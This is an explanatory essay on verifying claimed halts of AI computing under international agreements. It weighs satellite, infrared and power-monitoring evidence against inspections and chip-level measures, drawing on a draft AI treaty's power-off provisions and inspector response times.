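Satellite images have contradicted a company's public claim about a data center. On April 21, 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. FAS found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image from April 3, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. But a halt in AI workloads may not change a site's appearance the way construction does. FAS considers ordinary satellite images better suited to tracking construction than continuing activity, and it leaves thermal images to future research. It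 recommends satellite imagery as one part of verifying international agreements.

The main argument against relying on remote signals is that they measure power, while the claim is about computing. Proposals give this objection different weight, partly because they set different standards. Wasil and colleagues accept imperfect methods if the strengths of one cover the weaknesses of another, which they compare to stacking slices of Swiss cheese. They call infrared imaging particularly promising but warn that energy measurements may reveal only large violations. The standard in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is whether a method could withstand every known attempt to get around it. By that standard, satellite and infrared images only supplement six stronger layers of verification, which include chip security features, separate monitoring devices and whistleblowers. The paper also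 finds power readings too coarse to verify fully what a data center is running.

For a claimed halt, the better guide is the stricter view that combining methods works only if their weaknesses differ. Koopmanschap and Barten reasonably treat satellite images and power data as independent ways to find a hidden data center, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. But when the question is whether a known site has stopped its AI work, heat and grid load have the same weakness, since both measure only power. Bernstein likewise saw thermal images of enrichment plants as a support for inspections, not a replacement.

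Scher and Thiergart rate infrared satellites as highly feasible within a year for detecting large data centers in use, but they would rather track the chips than search for the buildings. A site with 5,000 H100s draws only about 6 MW, and several such sites could work together on one training run. They think physical access to data centers can often substitute for better monitoring technology until it is ready.

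In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues rate satellites and power monitoring as very useful for finding another country's sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents. For sites with 1,000, they rate satellites as only somewhat useful and give power monitoring no role. They expect measurements of power, heat and network traffic from a site's perimeter to provide only "some clues" about what the chips are doing. Reasonable assurance would probably require some combination of inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and security features in the chips.

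Under Article VII of the draft, if even those methods fall short, the operator must power the chips off, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually verify that they stay off. The treaty would not halt all AI, since existing models could keep running at monitored sites. But the power-off rule would make remote signals more useful, because they are much better at showing whether chips are powered off than at showing what running chips are doing. Another article calls for countries to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, which would make other computing a less plausible excuse for a high power load.

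Remote signals could also help detect a restart if inspectors were not always on site. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an international airport. Since 10,000 H100s would need about 28 hours to reach the treaty's training limit, inspectors who responded to a live load meter might arrive in time, but they would probably be too late to stop 50,000 H100s. An observer who depended on a usable satellite image every few days could miss either run.
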